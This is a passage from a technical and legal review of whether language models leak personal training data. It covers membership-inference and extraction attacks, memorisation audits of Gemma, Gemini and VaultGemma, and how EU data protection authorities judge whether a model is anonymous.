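*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that temporarily changes the model. The attacker adjusts the parameters once to make the right answer to a question less probable, then measures how the model's internal state has moved. A logistic regression takes seven numbers as input: the loss, the raw score of the answer and one summary of the hidden state, each before and after the adjustment, plus the distance the hidden state moved.

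The researchers tested three models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters on three sets of questions and answers. The attack had AUCs between 0.90 and 1.00, compared with 0.82 to 0.90 for Min-K%, the best of the other attacks.

However, the two groups differed in more than membership. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the members, which were factual questions with correct answers. The non-members were either facts from after the models' pre-training or questions with plausible but wrong answers. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France will respond differently to "Paris" and "Lyon", even if it never saw either question. Running the attack on the models before fine-tuning would show how much of the AUC comes from this difference.

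Most of the information was available before the adjustment, which added little. On WikiMIA questions, removing all four measurements taken after the adjustment lowered the AUC for the Llama model only from 0.960 to 0.950, a difference that could be chance with 200 test examples.

### Routing records

Mixture-of-experts language models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Operators may log the routing to balance the load or find faults. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these logs reveal fine-tuning data.

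The attacker sees the token probabilities and routing logs but not the parameters or hidden states. The attacker fine-tunes copies of the public base model on similar texts, trains a classifier on the copies' outputs and average routing, and applies it to the target model.

This study has much better controls. The researchers shuffled each collection of texts before dividing it into members and non-members. They then tried to separate the groups with four text-only classifiers, whose AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.53.

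Across three models and three kinds of text, a strong combination of output-based attacks identified 67% to 94% of training records at a 1% false-positive rate. Adding the routing logs raised this to 77% to 97%, a gain of 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. Logs that showed only which experts the router chose, without probabilities, were about as useful.

The router itself does not need to memorise anything. The gain was 9.0 points when the researchers froze the router's parameters during fine-tuning, and 8.4 when they trained them. Fine-tuning still changes the hidden states, and routing depends on them.

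The routing signal alone was weak, with an AUC of only 0.522 after one pass over the data, the amount of training used for the main results. Part of the gain may therefore arise because routing also reflects the kind of text being processed. This could help the classifier judge whether a probability is unusually high for that kind of text, much as separate thresholds for each document type did in the OLMo 2 experiment. An auditor could check this by replacing the target's routing logs with those of the public base model. If the gain remained, it would not be due to the target's logs leaking membership.

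Adding noise reduces the leak but makes the logs less useful. In one setting, strong noise cut the gain from 8.4 to 1.6 points, but the noisy logs had a correlation of only 0.59 with the originals. An operator who wants accurate logs should therefore restrict access to them as well as to the training data.

### Suppressing personal details inside the model

If personal details have a recognisable form inside a model, a developer might be able to block them there. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, examined a technique that uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a patient's name.

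To suppress a detail, the developer finds a feature that is active near it and subtracts that feature from the hidden state while the model runs. If z is the feature's strength at a token and d is its direction, the version in this study changes the hidden state h to

h′ = h − 2zd

Developers usually judge success by how much the log-probability of the personal detail falls. Lee and colleagues tested whether this measure is enough. They fine-tuned three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on synthetic medical notes, each with an invented name, patient number, phone number and e-mail address. They examined three layers per model and four types of detail, which gave 36 cases, and in each case chose the feature that reduced the detail's log-probability the most.

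The effect of changing each feature was compared with the effect of equally strong changes in random directions. If a random change lowers the probability of the personal detail just as much, the feature has no special connection to that detail, and changing it has simply disrupted the model.

They also checked whether the correct tokens moved down the model's ranking. Suppose the probability of the next token of Marta's surname falls from 0.9 to 0.4, while the next most likely token has a probability of 0.2. The log-probability of the correct token has dropped by 0.81, but a model that always picks the most probable token will still choose it.

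In 17 of the 36 cases, the average log-probability per token fell by at least 0.3, enough to look like a success. Only one case also showed a clear fall in the ranking and effects at least five times as large as those of random directions. Relaxing the requirement from five times to two times raised the number to three.

The one successful edit targeted names at the middle layer of a Llama model and changed accuracy on three general and medical tests by at most one percentage point. In two unsuccessful cases, accuracy fell by 12 to 34 points, so the lower probability of the names was probably part of a general loss of ability. In one layer of Gemma, each of 20 randomly chosen features suppressed names more than the selected feature did.

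The researchers acknowledge that choosing features by log-probability and then judging them by the same measure is partly circular, so they ran another analysis with features chosen because they were active just before a personal detail. For 146 of 150 features, switching the feature off gave a result within a factor of two of the result from a random change of the same size.

These results do not show that suppression always fails, because Lee and colleagues edited one feature at a time and did not try to extract the details afterwards. They cite an earlier method, PrivacyScalpel, that reportedly reduced e-mail leakage from 5.15% to zero while keeping over 99% of the model's performance. Such a method could be a useful filter for a developer who runs the model on its own servers, even if nobody knows exactly why it works.

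But the edit changes only the hidden states while the model is running. The parameters that produced the memorised name stay the same, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the edit. A developer who plans to publish the parameters therefore cannot treat suppression as deletion, even when it works.

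## Audits of released models by their developers and by outsiders

In many of the studies discussed so far, researchers trained or fine-tuned the models themselves, often on small or repetitive data. A developer preparing to release a large model can rarely afford to retrain it for an audit, but it has the training text and can check how much of it the model reproduces. Google has published such checks for several models, including the publicly downloadable Gemma family and the commercial Gemini family. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) cites similar audits in earlier reports, including Meta's report on Llama 3.

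### The 50-token test

Google's test has four steps:

1. The auditor samples passages from the training text.
2. The auditor gives the model 50 tokens of each passage and lets it write the next 50.
3. The auditor compares those 50 tokens with the original. A passage counts as exactly memorised if all of them match, and as approximately memorised if the edit distance is at most 10%. The edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, so the limit is five.
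4. The auditor runs a personal-data detector on the matching outputs.

The detector examines a personal detail only if the model also reproduces the text around it. Suppose the second half of a passage includes Marta Oyelaran's phone number, 01632 960147. If the model writes the right number but changes six of the surrounding words, the output fails the third step and never reaches the detector. Conversely, if the model gets everything right except a three-token surname, the output counts as approximately memorised, although it does not reveal the name.

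The usual version of the test also makes only one attempt per passage, with the model choosing the most probable token each time. As *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) explains, this can miss text that the model would produce if an attacker generated several continuations. If each random continuation has a probability p of being right, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

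If each of an attacker's attempts has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, while the single attempt in the test may fail every time.

### Google's results from Gemma 2 to Gemini 2.5

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) provided early evidence that such audits were necessary. It reported 604 memorised examples in a model's output, 16 of which contained private individuals' contact details.

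In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google reported memorisation rates below 0.1%, with higher rates for code, wiki pages and scientific text than for other sources. Using a detector that sorts personal data into three levels of severity, it found no high-severity data in the memorised outputs and less severe personal information in 0.00026% of memorised data.

That percentage is more likely to be a share of all the passages tested than of the memorised ones. If it were a share of memorised passages, even one case would require about 385,000 of them. At a memorisation rate below 0.1%, Google would have had to test more than 385 million passages to find that many.

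Google published Gemma 3's memorisation rates only in a chart, but described them as much lower than those of earlier models. The rates differed only slightly between the versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and were lower for the version with 1 billion. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google applied the test to more than 700,000 documents and again found much less memorisation than in earlier models.

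| Model | Passages tested | Memorisation | Personal data in memorised outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Number not given | Below 0.1% | No high-severity data, very little of lower severity |
| Gemma 3 | Number not given | Much lower than before | None found |
| Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 | Over 700,000 | Much lower than before | None found |

As memorisation fell, near-copies became a larger share of the memorised text. The ratio of approximate to exact memorisation was about 1.5 for the first Gemma, 14 for Gemini 1.5 and 24 on average for Gemma 3. An auditor who counted only exact matches in Gemma 3 would have missed about 96% of the cases. A near-copy can still contain a complete phone number, although Google considers approximate memorisation less severe.

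Google points out that its detector ignores context and raises many false alarms, so the results probably overstate the amount of personal data. That reasoning applies only when the detector flags something. When it flags nothing, the only possible errors are personal details it missed, and Google does not report the detector's recall on these outputs.

A result of zero also has a margin of error that depends on the sample size. If an auditor finds no cases in n random passages, the 95% upper limit on the true share is about 3/n. For 700,000 passages, the limit is about four in a million.

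Google also tested Gemini with a divergence attack, which fills the prompt with a repeated token to try to make the model stop behaving like an assistant and start writing training text. The test used 3,750 prompts built from 125 characters. The Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59% of the time, and roughly 0.2% of the diverged text matched training data. If the 0.2% is a share of diverged outputs, it amounts to about four matches, too few to estimate how often this attack would reveal personal details. The matching text was often boilerplate code or web content.

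### What Google disclosed about later models

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), published in July, contains no memorisation test. Google states that it filtered "certain personal information" out of the training data and removed post-training examples that showed such information. The model card for the largest version, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, also mentions the filtering but gives no memorisation results.

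Google may have run the test without publishing it, but readers cannot tell from these documents whether Gemma 4 memorises as little as Gemma 3, which kinds of personal information Google removed, or how much the filter missed.

Outsiders also have little information about the training data. *Gemma 4*, an assessment by the Dublin research group AIAL, marks down Google's public summary of that data, mainly for giving general information where more detail is required.

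According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, the model's training data includes data from users of Google's products, subject to Google's privacy policies and users' settings. Outside auditors can search the public web for passages to test, but they cannot look up private user data. Only Google, or an auditor it gives access to, can test directly how much of that data the model reproduces.

### VaultGemma's guarantee and Google's test

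In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters pre-trained entirely with differential privacy. The training text, mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles, was the same collection of 13 trillion tokens that Google had used for the largest Gemma 2 model. Google also used the same filters for personal information.

The privacy guarantee in *VaultGemma* has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It covers every use of a sequence during training. Google trained the model for 100,000 steps on about 518,000 sequences per step, which implies that it used each sequence about four times on average.

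Repeated copies of a document count as separate records, and Google's sampling could create them. Google built the sequences by sampling documents, joining short ones and splitting long ones. It sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times but could include a document up to seven times. A page about Marta that appeared once on the web could therefore be in seven sequences. The effective ε for its contents would be 14, which gives practically no protection.

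Google ran the 50-token test on VaultGemma with about one million passages and found no exact or approximate memorisation. Google had detected some memorisation in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. VaultGemma uses the architecture and training recipe from Gemma 2, so improvements made for Gemma 3 do not explain the result.

The test found no cases in one million, which is good evidence that VaultGemma rarely reproduces ordinary training text. However, the 95% upper limit on the rate is three in a million. The 13 trillion training tokens make 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so the model could complete up to about 390,000 of them without contradicting the test.

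The privacy guarantee also greatly reduced performance. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Google says VaultGemma is comparable in usefulness to non-private models from about five years earlier.

VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee does not cover data added in fine-tuning. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the model without differential privacy on planted e-mail addresses and phone numbers, and extracted fewer than half of them even when each appeared 50 times. They extracted at least half with 10 copies of each in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, and with 50 in Gemma-3-1B. Private pre-training may have made VaultGemma less prone to memorise later data, but the model may also learn new details more slowly because it is less capable.

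### An outside test with repeated text

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) tested VaultGemma on passages that a model is more likely to memorise (worst-case sampling), whereas Google selected passages at random from the training data (uniform sampling).

The researchers took 15,000 passages of 100 tokens from a benchmark based on the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models. They describe three conditions for including a passage:

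- It occurs at least five times in the Pile.
- Its first 50 tokens have only one continuation anywhere in the Pile.
- Some prompt can make a model produce the second half, which must not repeat itself or already appear in the first half.

The benchmark's designers had divided the text into tokens for a different model, so Diwan and colleagues converted it for VaultGemma and kept the 14,460 passages that survived the conversion intact. They then ran the 50-token test on VaultGemma and three models trained without differential privacy.

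| Model | Exact, one attempt | Within 10%, one attempt | Exact, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | – |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 of the passages exactly, 30% fewer than Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts, its rate rose by 29%, compared with 25% for Gemma 2 2B. When the models had to write 75 tokens correctly instead of 50, VaultGemma succeeded on 4.3% of passages and Gemma 2 2B on 7.8%.

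Diwan and colleagues conclude that differential privacy reduces memorisation of this kind but does not eliminate it. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the models differ in other ways. Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, and larger models tend to memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is closer in size but was trained on different data. A cleaner comparison would need a second VaultGemma trained on the same sequences without differential privacy.

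The 7.6% may also include passages that VaultGemma could complete without having memorised them. Software licences and other standard documents exist in many slightly different versions, so a model might reproduce one version after learning from others. The researchers did not test equally predictable passages that were absent from the training data, and they could not reliably identify any without access to that data.

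### How both results can be right

Google's 0% and the outsiders' 7.6% are percentages of different sets of text. Suppose 100,000 passages each occur ten times in the training data, and VaultGemma can complete 7.6% of them but nothing else. The copies of these passages make up one million of the 130 billion passages in the data. A random sample of one million passages would contain only about eight of these copies, and in more than half of such samples the model would complete none of them. Google's test would then find no memorisation, although someone with the right prompts could extract 7,600 different passages.

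Nor does the outside result contradict the privacy guarantee, which covers single sequences: at five copies, the effective ε is already 10.

One completion gives a rough idea of how often its text occurred in training. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character code that software uses to identify files, VaultGemma wrote the second half correctly. Each of the 20 missing characters has 16 possible values, so a blind guess would be right about once in 10²⁴ attempts. The model must therefore have memorised the hash.

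The hash was almost certainly in more than five training sequences. If it had been in only five, the guarantee would have limited the chance of this completion to about one in 2.6 million, making a success very unlikely even with 14,460 passages to try. More than five is plausible, because Google's training data is much larger than the Pile and can include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee stops giving any limit at 13 sequences, because δ is then greater than 1.

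These results are relevant to personal data because some personal details are also repeated many times. An office phone number may appear at the foot of every page of a website, and a forum signature under every post. However, Diwan and colleagues do not report how many of the 14,460 passages contained personal information, so the 7.6% is not a leakage rate for personal information.

### Real details from name prompts

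Diwan and colleagues also looked for personal information directly. They put common first names into templates such as "Email address of Alice is" and searched the web for the details in VaultGemma's answers. In 2 of 200 queries, they confirmed that the answer corresponded to a real person.

In the case the researchers describe, the model completed a first name with a surname and gave the person's employer, an e-mail address and a phone number. The researchers found a matching professional profile and confirmed that the e-mail address existed, but they confirmed only the country code of the phone number.

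The 200 queries probably contained far fewer different prompts, because the researchers list only six templates and ten names, which make 60 combinations. VaultGemma always chose the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. About 58 different prompts would be expected among 200 random draws, so the success rate per prompt could be higher than 1%, or both successes could be the same answer.

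The details may also have been guesses based on common names and address patterns. The researchers could have estimated how often guessing works by building names and addresses from the same patterns without the model and checking how many belonged to real people. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that their result is not calibrated evidence of memorisation, because they could not search the training data. The employee's details were also public, so an attacker would have learned little from even a memorised copy that they could not have found with a web search.

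### Choosing the sample and the auditor

Uniform sampling lets a developer estimate how much of its training text a model reproduces and compare one model with the next. It gives much weaker evidence about a particular kind of personal detail. If 1% of training passages contain a phone number, a uniform sample of one million passages includes about 10,000 with phone numbers. If the model completes none of those numbers, the upper limit on the share it would complete across all such passages is three in 10,000. If the developer instead sampled one million passages that all contain phone numbers, and the model again completed none, the limit would fall to three in a million.

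*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) recommends measuring extraction rates separately for sensitive text such as personal information. To do this, a developer could run its personal-information detector on the training text before sampling, choose passages with personal details and end each prompt just before the detail. The model would then have to produce only the detail, such as a phone number, so a few changed words elsewhere in the passage would no longer hide a leak. The developer could also report the results by number of copies in the training text, which would show how much repetition is dangerous.

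Worst-case sampling can reveal leaks that a uniform sample is likely to miss. One correct half of a hash is enough to show that VaultGemma memorised some repeated text. But the success rate depends on which passages the auditor selects, as it does with canaries. Nobody can therefore convert 7.6% into a rate for the whole training set or for the people in it. A worst-case audit that finds nothing is more reassuring than a uniform sample of equal size that finds nothing, provided the auditor chose passages the model was likely to memorise.

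Outside auditors can question a developer's choice of test. Diwan and colleagues did not need Google's permission to do so because VaultGemma's parameters are public, and they focused on text that Google's random sample was unlikely to include. Their main handicap was not having the training data, which would have let them count the copies of each passage, find comparable text that the model was not trained on, and check whether the employee's details were in the data.

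A developer could provide much of this without handing over the training data, by letting auditors submit a passage and telling them how many copies the data contains. This service would reveal whether someone's details were in the training data, so the developer would have to restrict it to auditors it trusts with that information.

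## What data protection law asks an audit to show

In the European Union, a developer's duties when sharing a trained model depend partly on whether the model contains personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and does not apply to anonymous information. A developer who can show that a model is anonymous may share it without following the GDPR. Otherwise the developer needs a legal basis for sharing it, must inform the people concerned and let them exercise their rights, and must keep the model secure. In either case, the GDPR applies to training on personal data.

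In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EDPB, which works to make national regulators apply the GDPR consistently, answered that December in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

### The test in Opinion 28/2024

Some models are meant to output details about people in their training data, such as a model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice. The EDPB considers that these models can never be anonymous. It wants regulators to judge all others case by case. For a model to be anonymous, two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used:

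- the likelihood that somebody could extract that person's data directly from the model, for instance by analysing its parameters
- the likelihood that somebody could obtain the data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, including people not meant to have access. They judge what is reasonably likely from objective factors, such as the training data and method, who can reach the model, what other information an attacker could find, the time and cost, and the available technology. A model that only a company's employees can use may need less testing than a public one, which anyone can attack in any way.

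The test must be met "for any data subject", but most of the scores auditors report are averages. If a model readily reveals the phone number of one patient in 10,000, an extraction rate of 0.01% looks excellent, but the likelihood of extraction is not insignificant for that patient. Finding no leaks in a random sample of training text, as Google did with several of its models, would therefore not be enough to pass.

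### What regulators should look for

The EDPB lists evidence that regulators can consider, but does not treat any item as decisive:

- how the developer chose its sources, and whether it filtered or pseudonymised the text
- whether the training method limits memorisation, for example through differential privacy
- any filters on the model's output, which do not protect against somebody who has the parameters
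- reviews that confirm the developer built the model as planned
- the results of attacks on the model, with a record of who ran them, when and how
- the ratio of training data to parameters, and estimates of the likelihood of re-identification.

The attacks include membership inference, attribute inference (deducing an unknown detail about a person), training data extraction, reconstruction and model inversion. Model inversion, unlike embedding inversion, works back from a model to its training data.

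The EDPB warns that a model's resistance to known attacks does not show that it would resist others. This matters because a developer could run only a weak test, such as membership inference without a reference model, and report that the model passed.

The burden of proof is on the developer. If a regulator cannot confirm from the developer's documents that the measures worked, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rules even if nobody has extracted personal information from the model.

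### The French procedure

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, turned the opinion into practical steps. It first published them in July 2025, according to Bouguettaya's *France*. An English version is *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026).

The developer first looks for warning signs, such as names or exact dates of birth in the training data, unusual or repeated records, a large number of parameters relative to the amount of data, overfitting, and fine-tuning on personal data. One sign can be enough to require attack tests, and tests may still be needed when there are none. In one of the CNIL's examples, a network learns to recognise household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the training data own a particular appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident about those homes, which would reveal that they were in the data.

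The CNIL expects most developers to have to attack their models, starting with the easiest methods. When an attack succeeds, the developer can either stop and assume that every type of training data is equally easy to extract, or continue with harder attacks and estimate the risk for each type separately. The CNIL's *PANAME* describes a software library, at least partly open source, that the regulator and its partners are building for such tests.

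If a model fails the audit, its developer can still put it inside a system that gives users no access to the parameters, limits who can use it and filters the output. If attacks on the whole system show that the remaining likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant, using the system may fall outside the GDPR, although the model itself is still covered.

An analysis can also later turn out to be wrong. If somebody extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the developer may have to report a data breach within 72 hours, and the CNIL can require it to retrain or remove the model. The developer is not necessarily at fault if its analysis was sound and the new attack was unforeseeable.

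### Hamburg's view that models store no personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had reached a very different conclusion five months before the EDPB's opinion. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argued that a language model stores no personal data, so merely holding a copy of one is not covered by the GDPR.

A language model splits a name such as "Mia Müller" into fragments like "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns how likely one fragment is to follow another. Hamburg's main argument is that neither the fragments nor these relationships refer to a particular person, whereas an IP address or a vehicle number is meant to point to something specific. If Hamburg is right, an attacker's abilities are irrelevant, because the model holds nothing that relates to anyone.

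The Hamburg data protection authority also doubts that extraction attacks prove a model stores personal data. A model can produce a true detail by coincidence, and an attacker usually needs the original training data to check. Under EU case law, a means of identification counts only if it is legal and does not take disproportionate effort, and the authority thinks these attacks may fail both tests. It adds that membership inference indicates whether a record was used in training, not whether the model stores it.

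If Hamburg is right, people can demand that a developer correct or erase their details in a model's inputs and outputs, but not in the model itself. An organisation could also lawfully use a model that somebody else had trained unlawfully. The EDPB agrees with this last point only if the model is anonymous. Otherwise, it expects the organisation to check how the developer obtained the data.

In reply to the main argument, the EDPB says that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that a model which has memorised personal data could itself be personal data.

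The technical evidence is mixed. VaultGemma completed the hash, which shows that parameters can preserve a specific string as well as general patterns of language. Hamburg's point about coincidence is stronger, since Luo and colleagues found that most of the e-mail addresses their models produced were easy to guess. Hamburg's point about effort fits large pre-trained models better than models fine-tuned on a small set of records. Nakka and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-J model that, when queried repeatedly, produced the right e-mail address at least once for most people. An attacker could check such answers without seeing the training data.

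National regulators are supposed to take "utmost account" of the EDPB's opinion, so they would find it hard to rule that no language model can contain personal data. Arguments about coincidence and effort can still affect their decision on a particular model.

### Data that is personal for one holder and anonymous for another

An organisation that pseudonymises a text by replacing the names can often restore them, while others cannot. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on pseudonymised data in *EDPS v SRB*, a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks. *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026) explains that the court held that such data is not automatically personal data for every recipient. But the court rejected the Board's argument that it need not tell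 people about a recipient who could not identify them, because that duty depended on whether the Board itself could identify them when it collected the data.

The EDPB applied the ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published in July 2026. Under the draft, data is anonymous if nobody relevant can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer information about the person. Data that fails one of these criteria needs further analysis. An organisation can assess each recipient's real abilities, or it can take the simpler and stricter route of assuming that everyone can use any available technique, as described in Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

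Under the draft, the likelihood of identification does not have to be zero, but a contract that forbids re-identification can only supplement technical protection. A dataset as a whole counts as anonymous only if everybody in it is protected, unless the organisation handles the personal and anonymous parts separately. Nobody can separate a model's parameters by patient, so one exposed patient would probably bring the whole model under the GDPR.

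In November 2025, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, proposed changing the definition of personal data. According to the National Law Review, the change was meant to match the court's ruling. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that a definition should state what personal data is, not what it is not.

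The member states sided with them. The states' negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, describes an earlier compromise, which stated that pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. The European Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiations could begin, so the existing definition remains in force.

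### A hospital that wants to share its model

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open model on 20,000 notes from 8,000 patients, after software has replaced the patients' names with invented ones. The hospital keeps the key that links the invented names to the real ones. It wants to give the model's parameters to a university for the university's own research.

The notes are still personal data for the hospital, which has the key, but they may not be for the university. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute, and whether the data is personal for the institute depends on whether the institute itself can identify patients. The same reasoning would probably apply to a model. If the university worked only on the hospital's instructions, the hospital's perspective would apply to both. If the university was likely to publish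 the model, the hospital would have to consider everyone who could download it.

The university may be able to identify patients without the key. If the model outputs a passage about a falconer with Fabry disease, a web search could lead to Marta Oyelaran. The hospital therefore has to test for indirect identifiers as well as names.

An audit also has to test for personal data from earlier training. The CNIL gives an example in which simple queries to a hospital's fine-tuned model reveal personal data from the public pre-training text. The GDPR then applies even if no patient's details have leaked. Harder attacks can still show whether the medical notes used for fine-tuning are at risk, which affects how much protection the model needs.

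The next table lists measurements that would give a regulator useful evidence. The last column shows what the hospital would have to decide for itself.

| Measurement | What it would show | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hand count of identifiers that the software missed | How many real details the model trained on | The acceptable miss rate |
| Extraction of missed names and rare details, compared with the original model | Whether a user could obtain them, and whether fine-tuning is responsible | The number of attempts and the acceptable success rate |
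| Reconstruction of names removed from the notes | Whether somebody with a pseudonymised note could recover the real name | The acceptable gain over guessing |
| Membership inference with a good reference model and comparable patients held out of training | Whether somebody with a patient's note could tell that it was used | The acceptable true-positive and false-positive rates |
| The same attacks after further fine-tuning | What the university could extract by training the model again | How much further training to test |
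| ε for each patient, if the hospital used differential privacy | A limit that holds for any attack | The largest acceptable ε |

Even if attacks recover no names, a lot of uncertainty may remain. Suppose staff check 500 notes at random and find that 10 still contain the patient's real name, which suggests about 400 such notes in the whole set. If attacks recover none of the 10 names, the 95% upper limit on the share they could recover is still 26%, or about 100 of the 400. To lower the limit to 1%, the hospital would need to test about 300 missed names, and would have to check about 15,000 notes by hand to find them.

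It would be cheaper to plant 300 notes about invented patients before training and leave their names in. If no attack recovered any of these names, the upper limit on the recovery rate would be about 1%, but this limit would apply only to invented names and the attacks the hospital tried.

Membership results are harder to interpret legally. Boutet and colleagues found that a membership test can still detect some patients after masking. The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks to test, but does not state what detection rate would make a model personal data. Differential privacy would provably limit that rate, but the law does not settle how low the limit must be. The hospital could argue that a positive result reveals little about a patient, but an addiction clinic could not easily do so, because being its patient suggests an addiction.

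US hospitals using Safe Harbor can check their data against a list of 18 identifiers, but European law has no comparable list for models, so two regulators could reach different decisions from the same measurements. The hospital can strengthen its case by choosing its limits before it runs the attacks and recording its reasons. If the results are still doubtful, it can withhold the parameters and let the university query the model through a restricted system, which would need its own attack tests.
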